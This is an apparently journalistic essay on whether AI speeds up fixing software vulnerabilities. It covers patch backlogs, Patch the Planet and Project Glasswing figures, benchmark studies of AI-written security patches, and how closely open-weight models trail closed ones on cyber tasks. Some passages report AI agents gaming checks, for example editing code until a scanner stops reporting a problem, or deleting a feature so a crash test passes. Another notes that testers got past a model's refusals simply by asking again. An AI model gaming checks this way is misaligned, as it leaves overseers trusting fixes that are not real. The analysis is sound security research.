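Programmers now use AI for much of their code, so some new flaws must come from AI. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) draws on a Linux Foundation study to argue that AI coding tools increase security debt (weaknesses a team has put off fixing). It adds that the tools make it more work to keep components up to date.

The survey that Help Net Security covered suggests how this could happen. People who used AI said it roughly halved the time they spent writing code. Only six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and about a quarter of maintainers had no way of checking AI-assisted code. Even if AI-assisted code has the same number of mistakes per line as code written by people, a team that produces twice as much code makes twice as many mistakes.

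None of these figures is a count of actual flaws, and a reliable count would be hard to make. About one contributor in five never mentions using AI, so researchers often can't tell which code came from AI.

The AI boom also creates flaws through new software that companies adopt quickly, whoever wrote the code. One example is vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models on their own servers, which few people would have needed before the boom. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, the public list from Patch the Planet, includes dozens of entries for vLLM. In several of them, a user sends one tiny image with misleading settings, and the server sets aside an enormous amount of memory to process it.

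So "broke" describes the old arrangements for handling flaws better than the flaws themselves, most of which people wrote. Bug bounties and 90-day delays worked while serious discoveries were rare and exploits took time to build.

### Why faster finding lengthens the queue

OpenAI's claim about patching can be tested first with simple arithmetic. Say the maintainers of the booking component can fix 10 flaws a month. While researchers report 8 a month, nothing waits for long. When AI raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 20 every month:

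backlog = (flaws reported per month − flaws fixed per month) × months

If the maintainers work through reports in order, a new one waits for the backlog divided by the number they fix each month. After six months, the figures look like this:

| Reported per month | Fixed per month | Backlog after 6 months | Wait for the newest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | None | Days |
| 30 | 10 | 120 | 12 months |
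| 30 | 20 | 60 | 3 months |
| 60 | 20 | 240 | 12 months |

Doubling the repair rate from 10 to 20 cuts the wait from a year to three months. But if the same AI also doubles the number of reports to 60, the wait returns to a year and the backlog is twice its original size. Tools that speed up finding and fixing equally therefore leave maintainers no better off while reports outnumber repairs.

A repair also has several stages, and the slowest one limits how many repairs get finished. Suppose a project's maintainers can confirm 12 flaws a month, write patches for 10, and review and release 15. An AI that writes 100 patches a month would raise their output only from 10 to 12, because they could still confirm only 12 flaws. Money for extra staff would help at every stage. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic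 and OpenAI, partly to help maintainers cope with security reports, according to Centrum.cz.

A long queue is less alarming if maintainers fix the dangerous flaws first. If three of each month's 30 flaws are serious, they could fix those immediately and leave the rest. This only works if the severity ratings are right, so Claude's inflated ratings matter.

A longer backlog doesn't mean that the software has got worse, either. A 20-year-old flaw was there before anyone reported it, and the supply of old flaws will eventually shrink if developers don't add new ones as quickly. The danger is that somebody else will find a flaw before it is patched. This does happen. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that developers had patched before Anthropic told them.

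### Patch the Planet's record

Patch the Planet is the best test of OpenAI's claim because it publishes its counts at each stage. To avoid sending maintainers poor reports, Trail of Bits' engineers check each finding first.

In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects. Trail of Bits (2026) listed 64 pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 37 (58%), and 51 public issues, of which 19 (37%) had led to a fix. The list excludes problems the engineers reported privately, which probably include many of the most serious ones.

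Much of the gap between the two percentages comes from Go, whose team asked for issues, not patches. The project list shows that all 18 Go issues were still open on 22 June. In the other projects, 19 of 33 issues (58%) had a fix. Maintainers wrote at least nine of the 37 merged pull requests, including all eight at aiohttp, so Trail of Bits' own engineers wrote at most 28 of those merged that week.

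Some of these were not security fixes. The engineers added automatic checks to python.org's code, a clearer confirmation message to the site that distributes Python packages, and new features to a cryptography library. Trail of Bits wrote that its best contributions were arguably neither bug fixes nor security fixes. Such work may prevent future flaws, but it makes the merged total a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities the programme has fixed.

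The programme then grew quickly. The table's August figures come from OpenAI, its 25 October figures from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), and its early November figures from Trail of Bits. Percentages are shares of all issues at each date.

| Date in 2026 | Codebases | Issues | Patches written | Patches merged | Issues without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
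| August | 41 | 858 | 263 (31%) | 143 (17%) | 595 (69%) |
| 25 October | 68 | 1,995 | 679 (34%) | 466 (23%) | 1,316 (66%) |
| Early November | 72 | 2,055 | 679 (33%) | 472 (23%) | 1,376 (67%) |

Two thirds of the issues still had no patch, in a programme with paid engineers, willing maintainers and some of the best models available. Between August and early November the engineers reported 1,197 more issues and wrote 416 more patches, or nearly three issues for every patch. The number of issues without a patch more than doubled, to 1,376. Patching those at the same pace would take most of a year, even if nobody looked for new ones. After 25 October the dashboard gained 60 issues and no patches, though it may have been slow to update.

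Merging patches improved more than writing them did. Maintainers had accepted 54% of the finished patches in August and 70% by early November. But the 472 merged patches and the 207 still open account for all 679 finished patches. Any that maintainers rejected seem to have been left out, which would make the acceptance rate look better than it was.

The two-thirds figure probably overstates the real backlog. Trail of Bits labels the 1,376 issues "reported + confirmed", but it also notes that its total includes reports that people closed during triage. The 1,376 is that total minus the patches written, so it must include some of those closed reports, which need no patch. Some maintainers may also prefer to write their own fixes, as aiohttp's did.

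The issues also differ in importance. Scapy, a tool for creating and examining network traffic, accounts for far more of the listed entries than any other project. Many of its entries describe ways that a malformed message can stop it from recording, and a hundred of these could matter less than one flaw that lets a stranger into a hospital's network. Some entries look nearly identical, such as two that concern the same fault in messages from IEC-104, a protocol for industrial equipment.

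Even with a generous allowance for closed and minor reports, the programme found problems faster than it fixed them. That supports OpenAI's main point, but it doesn't show that writing the patches caused the delay.

### Which part of the repair is slow

The aiohttp maintainers wrote and reviewed fixes quickly, merging seven of the eight within one five-hour period. They knew the code, and the reports they received were accurate. Well-staffed companies can move fast too, as Mozilla and the Chrome developers did. A patch may take an afternoon if a good report reaches someone who has time to read it.

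Much of the work comes earlier, in producing a good report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft searched six open-source projects with AI. The system flagged 9,791 possible problems, according to Centrum.cz. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest, and security specialists checked what remained. The companies then sent maintainers 99 reports, about 1% of the original number, each with a proposed fix. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of them.

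The pilot suggests that maintainers can keep up with a small number of checked reports that come with patches. It also shows how much work somebody must first put into checking reports and writing patches. If the companies had sent all 9,791 reports and a maintainer had spent ten minutes on each, reading them would have taken more than 1,600 hours, or most of a year's full-time work.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing ran into the same limit. Garrity reported that nearly five months after the project began, Anthropic had about 26,000 findings, but only 2,736 of them had reached its public ledger. Anthropic called independent human triage and review the "rate limiting step". By that account, the slowest stage comes before the maintainer hears about the flaw.

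Maintainers then have their own backlog. In a report that longform.social reposted, Anthropic wrote that some had asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. This evidence matches OpenAI's claim most closely, since these maintainers named patching itself as the difficulty. One participant in Patch the Planet described having "hundreds of actionable bug reports, many with proposed fixes", and another said it would take a while to get through them all. Both were praising the programme, but maintainers still need time to review proposed fixes.

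Anthropic's totals show how slowly such reports lead to patches. By 22 May, the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Patch the Planet's merged patches equalled 23% of its issues, even though its issue count includes reports that turned out not to need a fix. Its rate is probably higher partly because it sends engineers and patches along with its reports. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic gave priority to serious flaws, which may be harder to fix, and can count only the patches it hears about.

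Anthropic's figures also have problems. Garrity found that the company's dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the early findings had been patched, and he thought there was "something fishy" about the data.

OpenAI's claim is therefore right if "patching" means every step between an unverified finding and a safe system. OpenAI may have meant this, since its post lists those steps, from validating the flaw to helping teams deploy the fix. If "patching" means only writing new code, the claim is true for some overstretched projects but not for others, and for many flaws the longest delay begins after the patch is finished.

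### From merged to installed

A fix can be public and still be missing from the version that people install. Developers usually fix the main branch, their current working copy of the code, and then copy the fix into the older versions they still support, but sometimes nobody copies it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research that looked for these omissions, which Nisimi calls "backport gaps". Bressers noted that such searches used to be very hard and are now very easy. Easier searches help attackers as well as defenders, because the public fix reveals a vulnerability that is still present in the released software.

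After the release, every organisation that uses the software has to notice the update, test it and install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) summarised an October report by IBM and Red Hat that collected figures on this delay. In one study, organisations took an average of about 55 days to fix high-severity and critical flaws in their applications. Another found that about half of the flaws in third-party components, such as the clinic's booking component, were still unfixed after 358 days.

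Compared with that half-life, the customary 45 days before finders may publish a flaw's details looks very short. If organisations fix such flaws at a steady rate, they will have fixed only about 8% after 45 days and about 16% after 90. Real repairs are less regular, and companies tend to fix dangerous flaws sooner. Attackers may also be unable to reach some of the remaining flaws, which gives companies little reason to hurry with those. But even the 55-day average for serious flaws is longer than 45 days.

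Part of the delay comes from the labor and money needed to apply a patch. IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that helps Java programs exchange data. They estimated that 285,000 applications might need the repair, which would take 5.7 million hours of engineering work and cost $712.5 million. That is 20 hours and $2,500 per application after the patch exists. A company with 50 such applications would need 1,000 hours to repair this one flaw.

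In the dental clinic example, writing the patch faster barely shortens the time patients are exposed. Suppose that confirming the booking flaw takes two days, writing the patch two, reviewing it five and releasing it seven. A clinic that updates twice a year then waits about 91 days on average to install the patch, so its patients are exposed for about 107 days. An AI that writes the patch in ten minutes would reduce this to about 105. If the clinic updated monthly, even without the AI, the average wait would fall to about 15 days and the total to about 31.

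## Can patches written by AI be trusted?

Once a team merges a patch, it usually closes the report. If the patch is wrong, the flaw remains while people believe it has been fixed.

### What a correct patch must do

A correct patch removes the cause of the vulnerability as well as the symptom shown in the proof of concept. It also covers sibling cases, which are other inputs or parts of the program where the same mistake does harm, and it preserves legitimate behaviour. The wholesaler's invoice patch failed the last two requirements because it missed the PDF page and locked out the bookkeepers.

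A wrong patch can look finished. Suppose the wholesaler charges £60 for each van delivery and spreads the charge over the sacks in an order. A program does the sums every night. One evening a café orders 0 sacks, the program tries to divide by zero, and it stops before it has billed anyone. The wholesaler asks an AI model to fix the crash, and the model adds two lines:

```
def read_order(form):
    return Order(sacks=int(form["sacks"]))

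def van_charge_per_sack(order):
    if order.sacks == 0:    # new
        return 0            # new
    return 60 / order.sacks
```

An order for 0 sacks no longer stops the program, and the wholesaler's tests all pass because they use ordinary orders. But the mistake is in `read_order`, which accepts any whole number. The program that prints packing labels also divides by the number of sacks, so an order for 0 still crashes it. A café can also order −5 sacks, and the billing program will credit the café for coffee it never bought. A correct patch would make `read_order` refuse any number below 1, which would protect every program that uses the order later. Refusing orders below 5 would also stop the attack, but it would turn away small cafés.

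*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler translates each program into simpler instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When an operation involves 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a single list. One condition in the compiler contained the wrong number, so it sometimes left 15 values separate. The virtual machine then treated the first value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

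The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead changed the virtual machine, where the crash had happened, to check that the first value was a list. This stopped the crash in the proof of concept, which involved editing text, but a similar operation on lists still read the wrong memory. And if the first loose value happened to be a list, the program passed the new check and silently produced a wrong answer.

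### Team Atlanta's review of 630 patches

Some errors in patches pass automatic tests, so somebody has to read the patches to count them. Researchers at Georgia Tech did this for Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). They used 63 crashes from 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The flaws came from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Experts had planted them in real code, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the right patch.

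The researchers tested ten configurations, which combined four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent got the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log. After each attempt, software compiled the patched program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to three attempts in total. The researchers then read all 630 patches, one for each combination of crash and configuration, and checked 456 of them a second time.

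The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes (71%). About a fifth of their patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, or roughly 11 of 56 for one such configuration. The weakest configuration fixed about 36 crashes (57%), and around 40% of its passing patches were wrong.

An earlier study tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on the same 63 crashes. It fixed 33, and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. About a year later, the best agents had roughly halved that share. Changing the model mattered more than changing the agent software around it.

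Across all ten configurations, 145 wrong patches passed the automatic checks. The researchers sorted them by type of error, and some patches had more than one type.

| Type of error | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Adds a correct check for a missing value, then exits early and skips later work |
| Treats the symptom and leaves the cause | 38 | Enlarges a block of memory instead of correcting the sum that overran it |
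| Adds a check that is too weak | 28 | Sets a size limit that still allows enormous requests for memory |
| Uses the wrong function or data type | 15 | Relies on a length that the attacker supplies |
| Chooses the wrong kind of protection | 15 | Allows some remote lookups in the logging library Log4j2, where the correct fix turns them all off |
| Divides the reviewers | 4 | Offers a reasonable but imperfect repair |

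About a third of these errors were side effects on legitimate users. Most of the rest left attackers some way in.

The 145 wrong patches that got past the checks were also concentrated in 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and the other 29 had none. Some flaws seem to be easy for any current agent, so reviewers could save a lot of time if they knew in advance which ones.

The researchers also tried generating several patches and choosing the best. They gave GPT-5.3 Codex the passing patches from groups of three to ten agents and asked it to pick one, without telling it which were correct. On the vulnerabilities where at least one agent had failed, its choices beat every individual agent at almost every group size and tied with the best agent at the others. Three agents were usually enough, since adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result.

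This is probably because a patch that only suppresses a crash looks worse beside one that repairs the cause. But choosing can't help when every candidate is wrong, and running three agents costs about three times as much as running one. Reading the patches took so much work that the researchers ran each configuration only once, so a difference of two or three patches between configurations could be luck.

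### Newer models on harder flaws

Team Atlanta's models date from February 2026. In September, Shen and colleagues published results for later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested 11 agent configurations on 213 patching tasks from 32 C and C++ projects and graded the patches automatically but much more strictly.

The researchers first had to stop the agents from reproducing patches from memory. On an older benchmark built from public vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' original fixes from years before, which suggested that the models remembered them. So the researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. The share of apparently memorised patches fell almost to zero.

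The researchers then used fuzzing to create other inputs that triggered the same flaw, along with harmless inputs that the program handled normally. A patch had to stop every harmful input and pass the project's own tests. On the harmless inputs, the patched program also had to produce the same output as a version the researchers had repaired and checked by hand.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original proof-of-concept attack in 97.2% of tasks, stopped all the variants in 81.7%, and met every requirement in only 59.2%. Of the 207 patches that blocked the original attack, 81 (39%) failed at least one other requirement.

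That is about twice the error rate of Team Atlanta's best configurations, but it doesn't mean that models got worse, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct repair lies outside all the functions named in the crash report. Many agents patch near the crash, which will usually fail on these flaws. Newer models did better on these tasks. With the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. Their patches stopped the original proof of concept at nearly equal rates, 96.2% and 98.1%, so a team that ran only that check would have missed most of the errors and most of the improvement.

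Of Codex's 81 wrong patches, 41 added a narrow check near the crash, much like the two lines in the billing program. Other agents made cruder mistakes. Buttercup, which Trail of Bits built for the AI Cyber Challenge, stopped a memory error in the network analysis tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details from encrypted connections. This blocked the proof of concept but also disabled the feature.

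Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the strict grading still left part of the cause unfixed.

These results are still far better than those of early 2025. When Meta introduced its benchmark AutoPatchBench, the models' patches stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but they also passed further fuzzing and a comparison with the correct repair in only 5% to 11% of cases. Meta used a simple patching program and easier flaws, each confined to a single function.

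### Why the reported failure rates differ

The press has reported two more alarming figures. One is that about half of AI patches fail, usually because the model closes only the attack route shown in the proof of concept. It comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026).

The researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in software including Linux and Chrome, that had to be fixed in several places. They generated patches with GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each vulnerability and model, they tried three setups and nine prompts, generating 20 patches for each combination. They removed 400 of the resulting 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the existing fix.

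Of the remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. By far the most common of these problems was failing to close every route to the vulnerability, which happened in 49.3% of all patches, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

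Some of the working patches were fragile too. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs. Spring AI passed users' text to a component that could run the text as code. The models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the text first. An attacker may find characters that these patches miss, so a better patch would replace the component with a restricted one.

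Some of the prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the information was all correct and fell to 15% when some was wrong. A developer who gives the model a confident but mistaken diagnosis could therefore halve its chance of success, although most attempts failed to produce a clean fix even with correct information.

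The grading is the study's weakest part. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the full paper, points out that the two tested models graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained a particular new mistake, and the graders caught it in 24. The graders had treated the Linux maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, but that fix contained the same mistake, which the maintainers corrected in their next change.

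So the true share of clean fixes could be lower than 26%. The Linux example also shows that human experts write faulty security patches, but 1Password did not measure how often. Testing thousands of patches does not make up for having only six vulnerabilities, all chosen for their difficulty. Trail of Bits objected that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its limits on cost and tools may have reduced the models' performance.

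The other figure is that one in five patches that pass all tests still break the application. AI Productivity's *1 in 5 AI-Generated Security Patches That Pass Tests Still Break Production* reports this result from SCA RemBench, a benchmark that tested three AI coding tools on repairing 25 open-source projects. SCA stands for software composition analysis, the search for vulnerable third-party components in a program. Much of the repair work is updating a component to its corrected version and adapting the code that depends on it, as the dental clinic's developers might have to do with the booking component.

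In Express.js, a toolkit for building websites, an AI tool replaced some helper functions with empty ones. The tests passed because none of them checked those functions, but the website then misread the search terms and settings in its web addresses. In quic-go, a networking library, a tool used an error code from the wrong package, so the program could no longer recognise certain network failures.

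The 18% failure rate itself is less convincing, because AI Productivity appears to have derived it from a score of about 82 out of 100. That score combines compatibility (50%), correctness (30%) and precision (20%), so a tool could get 82 with 25 clumsy patches that all worked. The more useful result is that the score rose by 7.4 points when the tools had to plan first, by listing what had changed between the two versions and which parts of the code those changes affected.

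A benchmark called DEPBENCH uses a stricter test for the same kind of work. According to *Update from Hell* (2026), an agent passes the benchmark's hidden tests only if it both updates the component and repairs the surrounding code.

| Source | What the agents had to repair | How the patches were judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted flaws in varied projects | People read every patch | 20% of the best agents' passing patches were wrong |
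| Shen and colleagues | 213 flaws with causes far from the crash | Many inputs, output comparisons and project tests | 39% of the best agent's patches that stopped the original attack were wrong |
| 1Password | 6 recent flaws that needed changes in several places | The tested models graded them, with some human review | 74% of all patches were not clean fixes |
| AI Productivity, on SCA RemBench | Vulnerable components in 25 projects | A weighted score | About 82 points out of 100 |

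The results differ mostly because the tests used different kinds of flaws and counted different sets of patches. Team Atlanta wanted a broad range of flaws, while the next two tests used flaws chosen for being hard. The first two percentages cover only patches that had already passed a basic check, while 1Password's covers every patch it graded. For an ordinary mix of flaws, one wrong patch in five is a reasonable working figure, though it comes from the best agents of early 2026. GPT-6 models may do better, but none of these results cover them.

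### Evidence from real projects

In real projects, people usually correct or reject bad patches before merging them. The maintainers who praised Patch the Planet's patches, for example, were judging work that Trail of Bits' engineers had already checked. One maintainer, who was glad to have "an experienced cryptography reviewer" prepare patches, was praising a person as much as a model.

Trail of Bits has since published a field report, *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?*, along with two plugins. One helps an agent develop a patch, and the other has an agent look for regressions, meaning things that worked before the patch and no longer do. The firm evidently considers side effects common enough to need a separate check.

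Google has used AI patches on a much larger scale. Its Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of the browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). One agent proposes several fixes for a bug, and a critic agent evaluates them and sends back comments. Other agents write tests and run them on the systems that Chrome supports. A developer then reviews the result.

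Google wrote that models now generate candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities. The 1,072 figure covers all fixed bugs, including some that developers repaired themselves and others where they may have rewritten the model's version. Still, Google now relies on this process for a browser that billions of people use, and it has a great deal to lose if that browser breaks.

Neither project reports how often its patches fail after merging. Google monitors its release versions for new crashes and regressions but, as the newsletter AppSec Santa pointed out, gave no count of either. AppSec Santa also looked for a published rate of reverted AI security fixes from any company or researcher and found none. Trail of Bits says it has data comparing human and agent patches from its consulting work and from Patch the Planet, but the programme's public dashboard counts accepted patches without showing how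 many maintainers later reversed or corrected.

A maintainer's decision to merge a patch is good evidence that it fixes the flaw, but not proof. The Linux maintainers merged their own faulty fix, and Shen and colleagues discarded some candidate tasks because the developers' official patch had not removed the cause of the flaw. A fair field test would follow AI and human patches for similar flaws for several months and count how many of each needed further repair.

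### What one error in five means for 1,000 patches

Suppose a company takes 1,000 AI-written patches that have passed every automatic check and merges them all without review. If one in five is wrong, it has merged 200 wrong patches. Going by Team Atlanta's breakdown of error types, about 70 of those would mainly disrupt the software's normal behaviour. Around 125 would leave some way to attack it, while the company's records listed the flaws as fixed.

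With human review, the outcome depends on how many wrong patches the reviewers catch and how many correct ones they reject by mistake:

wrong patches merged = 200 × (1 − share of wrong patches caught)

correct patches merged = 800 × (1 − share of correct patches rejected)

The table assumes that reviewers reject one correct patch in ten.

| Review | Wrong patches merged | Correct patches merged | Wrong share of merged patches |
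|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Catches half of the errors | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Catches 80% | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Catches 95% | 10 | 720 | 1% |

If a hurried review catches half of the errors, about one in eight merged patches will still be wrong. Nobody has measured how many errors reviewers catch in practice. Team Atlanta's researchers found 145, but they studied the patches full time and knew that many would be wrong. A volunteer reviewing 30 patches in their spare time will probably miss more.

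The assumption about correct patches may also be too generous. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes and, for comparison, 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. The study covered general code changes, and reviewers could object to style as well as errors. If security reviewers were equally strict, they would send back 256 of the 800 correct patches. Most of those would presumably be accepted after revision, but each would take more of the maintainers' time.

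Reviewing a patch also costs much more than writing one. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5, including basic validation, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $2,100. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends an hour on each patch, reviewing 1,000 patches would cost $100,000 and take one person about six months of full-time work.

The company could save some review time by reviewing patches according to risk. A small change to an internal tool might need only a few minutes, while a change to the login page deserves an hour. The company could also generate three patches for each flaw and look hardest at those that differ in substance. However, if the agents all made the same mistake, their patches would agree and get less scrutiny.

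1Password's researchers went further and said that a patch with no human review does more harm than good on average, TechRadar reported. That could be true of the difficult flaws they studied. If one patch in five is wrong, merging them all would still close most of the 1,000 vulnerabilities, which is better for security than leaving them all open. The harm comes mainly from side effects. If a patch locks the dental clinic's receptionists out of the appointment book, the clinic may lose more than it would have from a flaw no attacker had noticed.

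### When one model finds the flaw and judges the fix

After writing a patch, Codex Security repeats the original attack and looks for ways around the patch. One objection is that the same model finds the flaw, writes the patch and tests it. If it misdiagnoses the flaw, it may patch the wrong problem and then test only for that problem. In the billing example, a model that misdiagnoses the flaw as division by zero will test its patch with an order for 0 sacks, and the patch will pass.

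Some checks don't depend on the model's opinion, such as running the attack again to see whether the program still crashes. This is why Anthropic, in comments to 1Password, recommended verifying patches by running the program instead of inspecting the code, with experts doing the final review. But the model may still choose which attacks to run, and the tests above show that most wrong patches block the obvious attack.

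An agent can also end up trying to pass the check instead of fixing the problem. AppSec Santa warns that if an agent can keep changing the code until a scanner stops reporting a problem, a clean scan is no longer good evidence that the problem is fixed. Buttercup's deletion in nDPI would pass a check that looked only for the crash.

Separating the writing of patches from their review helps to some extent. Google uses different agents to write and criticise fixes, but it hasn't published how often the critic rejects one. In Team Atlanta's experiment, GPT-5.3 Codex chose well among patches from several models, even though some came from agents running GPT-5.3 Codex itself. But comparing several patches is easier than finding the fault in a single plausible one.

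Having a second company's model check a patch doesn't guarantee that the patch is correct either. In 1Password's study, GPT-5.5 and Claude graded their own and each other's patches, and together they missed most instances of the repeated Linux mistake. Much of that failure came from their faulty answer key, which shows that two models with the same wrong information can make the same error.

Fuzzing gives more independent evidence because it produces inputs that the model didn't choose. In Shen and colleagues' tests, fuzzing that started from the original proof of concept typically found 33 more inputs that triggered the same flaw. For real projects, where no correct version exists yet, Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the program's output before and after the patch to look for side effects.

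Both methods could miss the fault in the wholesaler's billing program. Fuzzing the order form would soon produce an order for −5 sacks, but that order doesn't crash anything, and the program issues the same credit before and after the patch. To recognize the credit as an error, someone has to know that the wholesaler never buys coffee back.

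## Does wider access help defenders more than attackers?

OpenAI expects criminals to have capable models within months, whatever it does. It argues for wide access so that defenders can find and fix flaws in their own code before then. OpenAI relies on identity checks to keep attackers from getting the same early access, and on defenders to use the time well.

The argument for wider access can fail at any of three steps. If attackers were years behind, a small programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing would have time to work through the most important software. If the access checks let attackers through, early access helps them too. A defender who finds 50 flaws but fixes none is no safer, and the list of flaws could be stolen.

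### How soon attackers get similar models

In its April action plan, OpenAI wrote that models with advanced cyber abilities would almost certainly spread around the world. The best public measure of that spread is how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Users can remove an open-weight model's safety training and run it where no company can monitor its use.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The two models rarely refused tasks, and when DeepSeek's did, the testers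 got past the refusal by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The institute warned that its result couldn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the big jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Several later tests are relevant to that question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* collects outside tests of GLM-5.3. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a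 November test of a DeepSeek model by the evaluation company Vals AI.

| Open-weight model | Task | Its result | Closed models' result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Turn 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into exploits that run any code | 0 | 20 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
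| GLM-5.3 | Reproduce known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | eWeek |
| GLM-5.3 | Build exploits for V8 (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | eWeek |
| GLM-5.3 | Develop working attacks in Anthropic's test | 12% | 14% (Mythos) | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Complete Irregular's long attack scenarios at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, similar test) | The Straits Times |
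| DeepSeek | Break into two simulated company networks | 73% | 81% (OpenAI's most advanced Daybreak model) | The Geek |

Open-weight models have caught up in reproducing known flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for vetted users, scored 85.6% on CyberGym in June, and Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 less than two months later. Each company ran its own test, so a one-point difference means little. Most tests on exploits and long attacks still show a clear gap, though the gap was small in Anthropic's. The US standards agency, NIST, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

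In four months, OpenAI's models went from failing to take over a well-defended test network to succeeding. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), published in December, described a simulated company network that the UK institute had built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, if open-weight models follow with the same lag, criminals could have similar capabilities in 2027.

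Having the model doesn't make someone a good attacker. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could repurpose GLM-5.2 for hacking. But many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had seen in real use were not very good, according to GuidePoint's version of the story, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

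OpenAI was right that attackers would not have to wait long. A short lag is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't determine how many people should have early access, because Anthropic used almost the same forecast to defend limiting access to a short list. The short lag also limits the damage if a criminal tricks OpenAI into approving him, since he gains only a few months over criminals who wait for the next free model. As the lag shrinks, early access becomes less dangerous but also less useful.

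OpenAI's argument assumes that it can't affect how quickly its rivals progress, which may be wrong. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have built GLM-5.2 partly by training it on other models' answers (distillation). They suspected GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the sources. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion is unproved. If it is correct, access to American models is one reason that free models are catching up.

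### Who gains more from the same model

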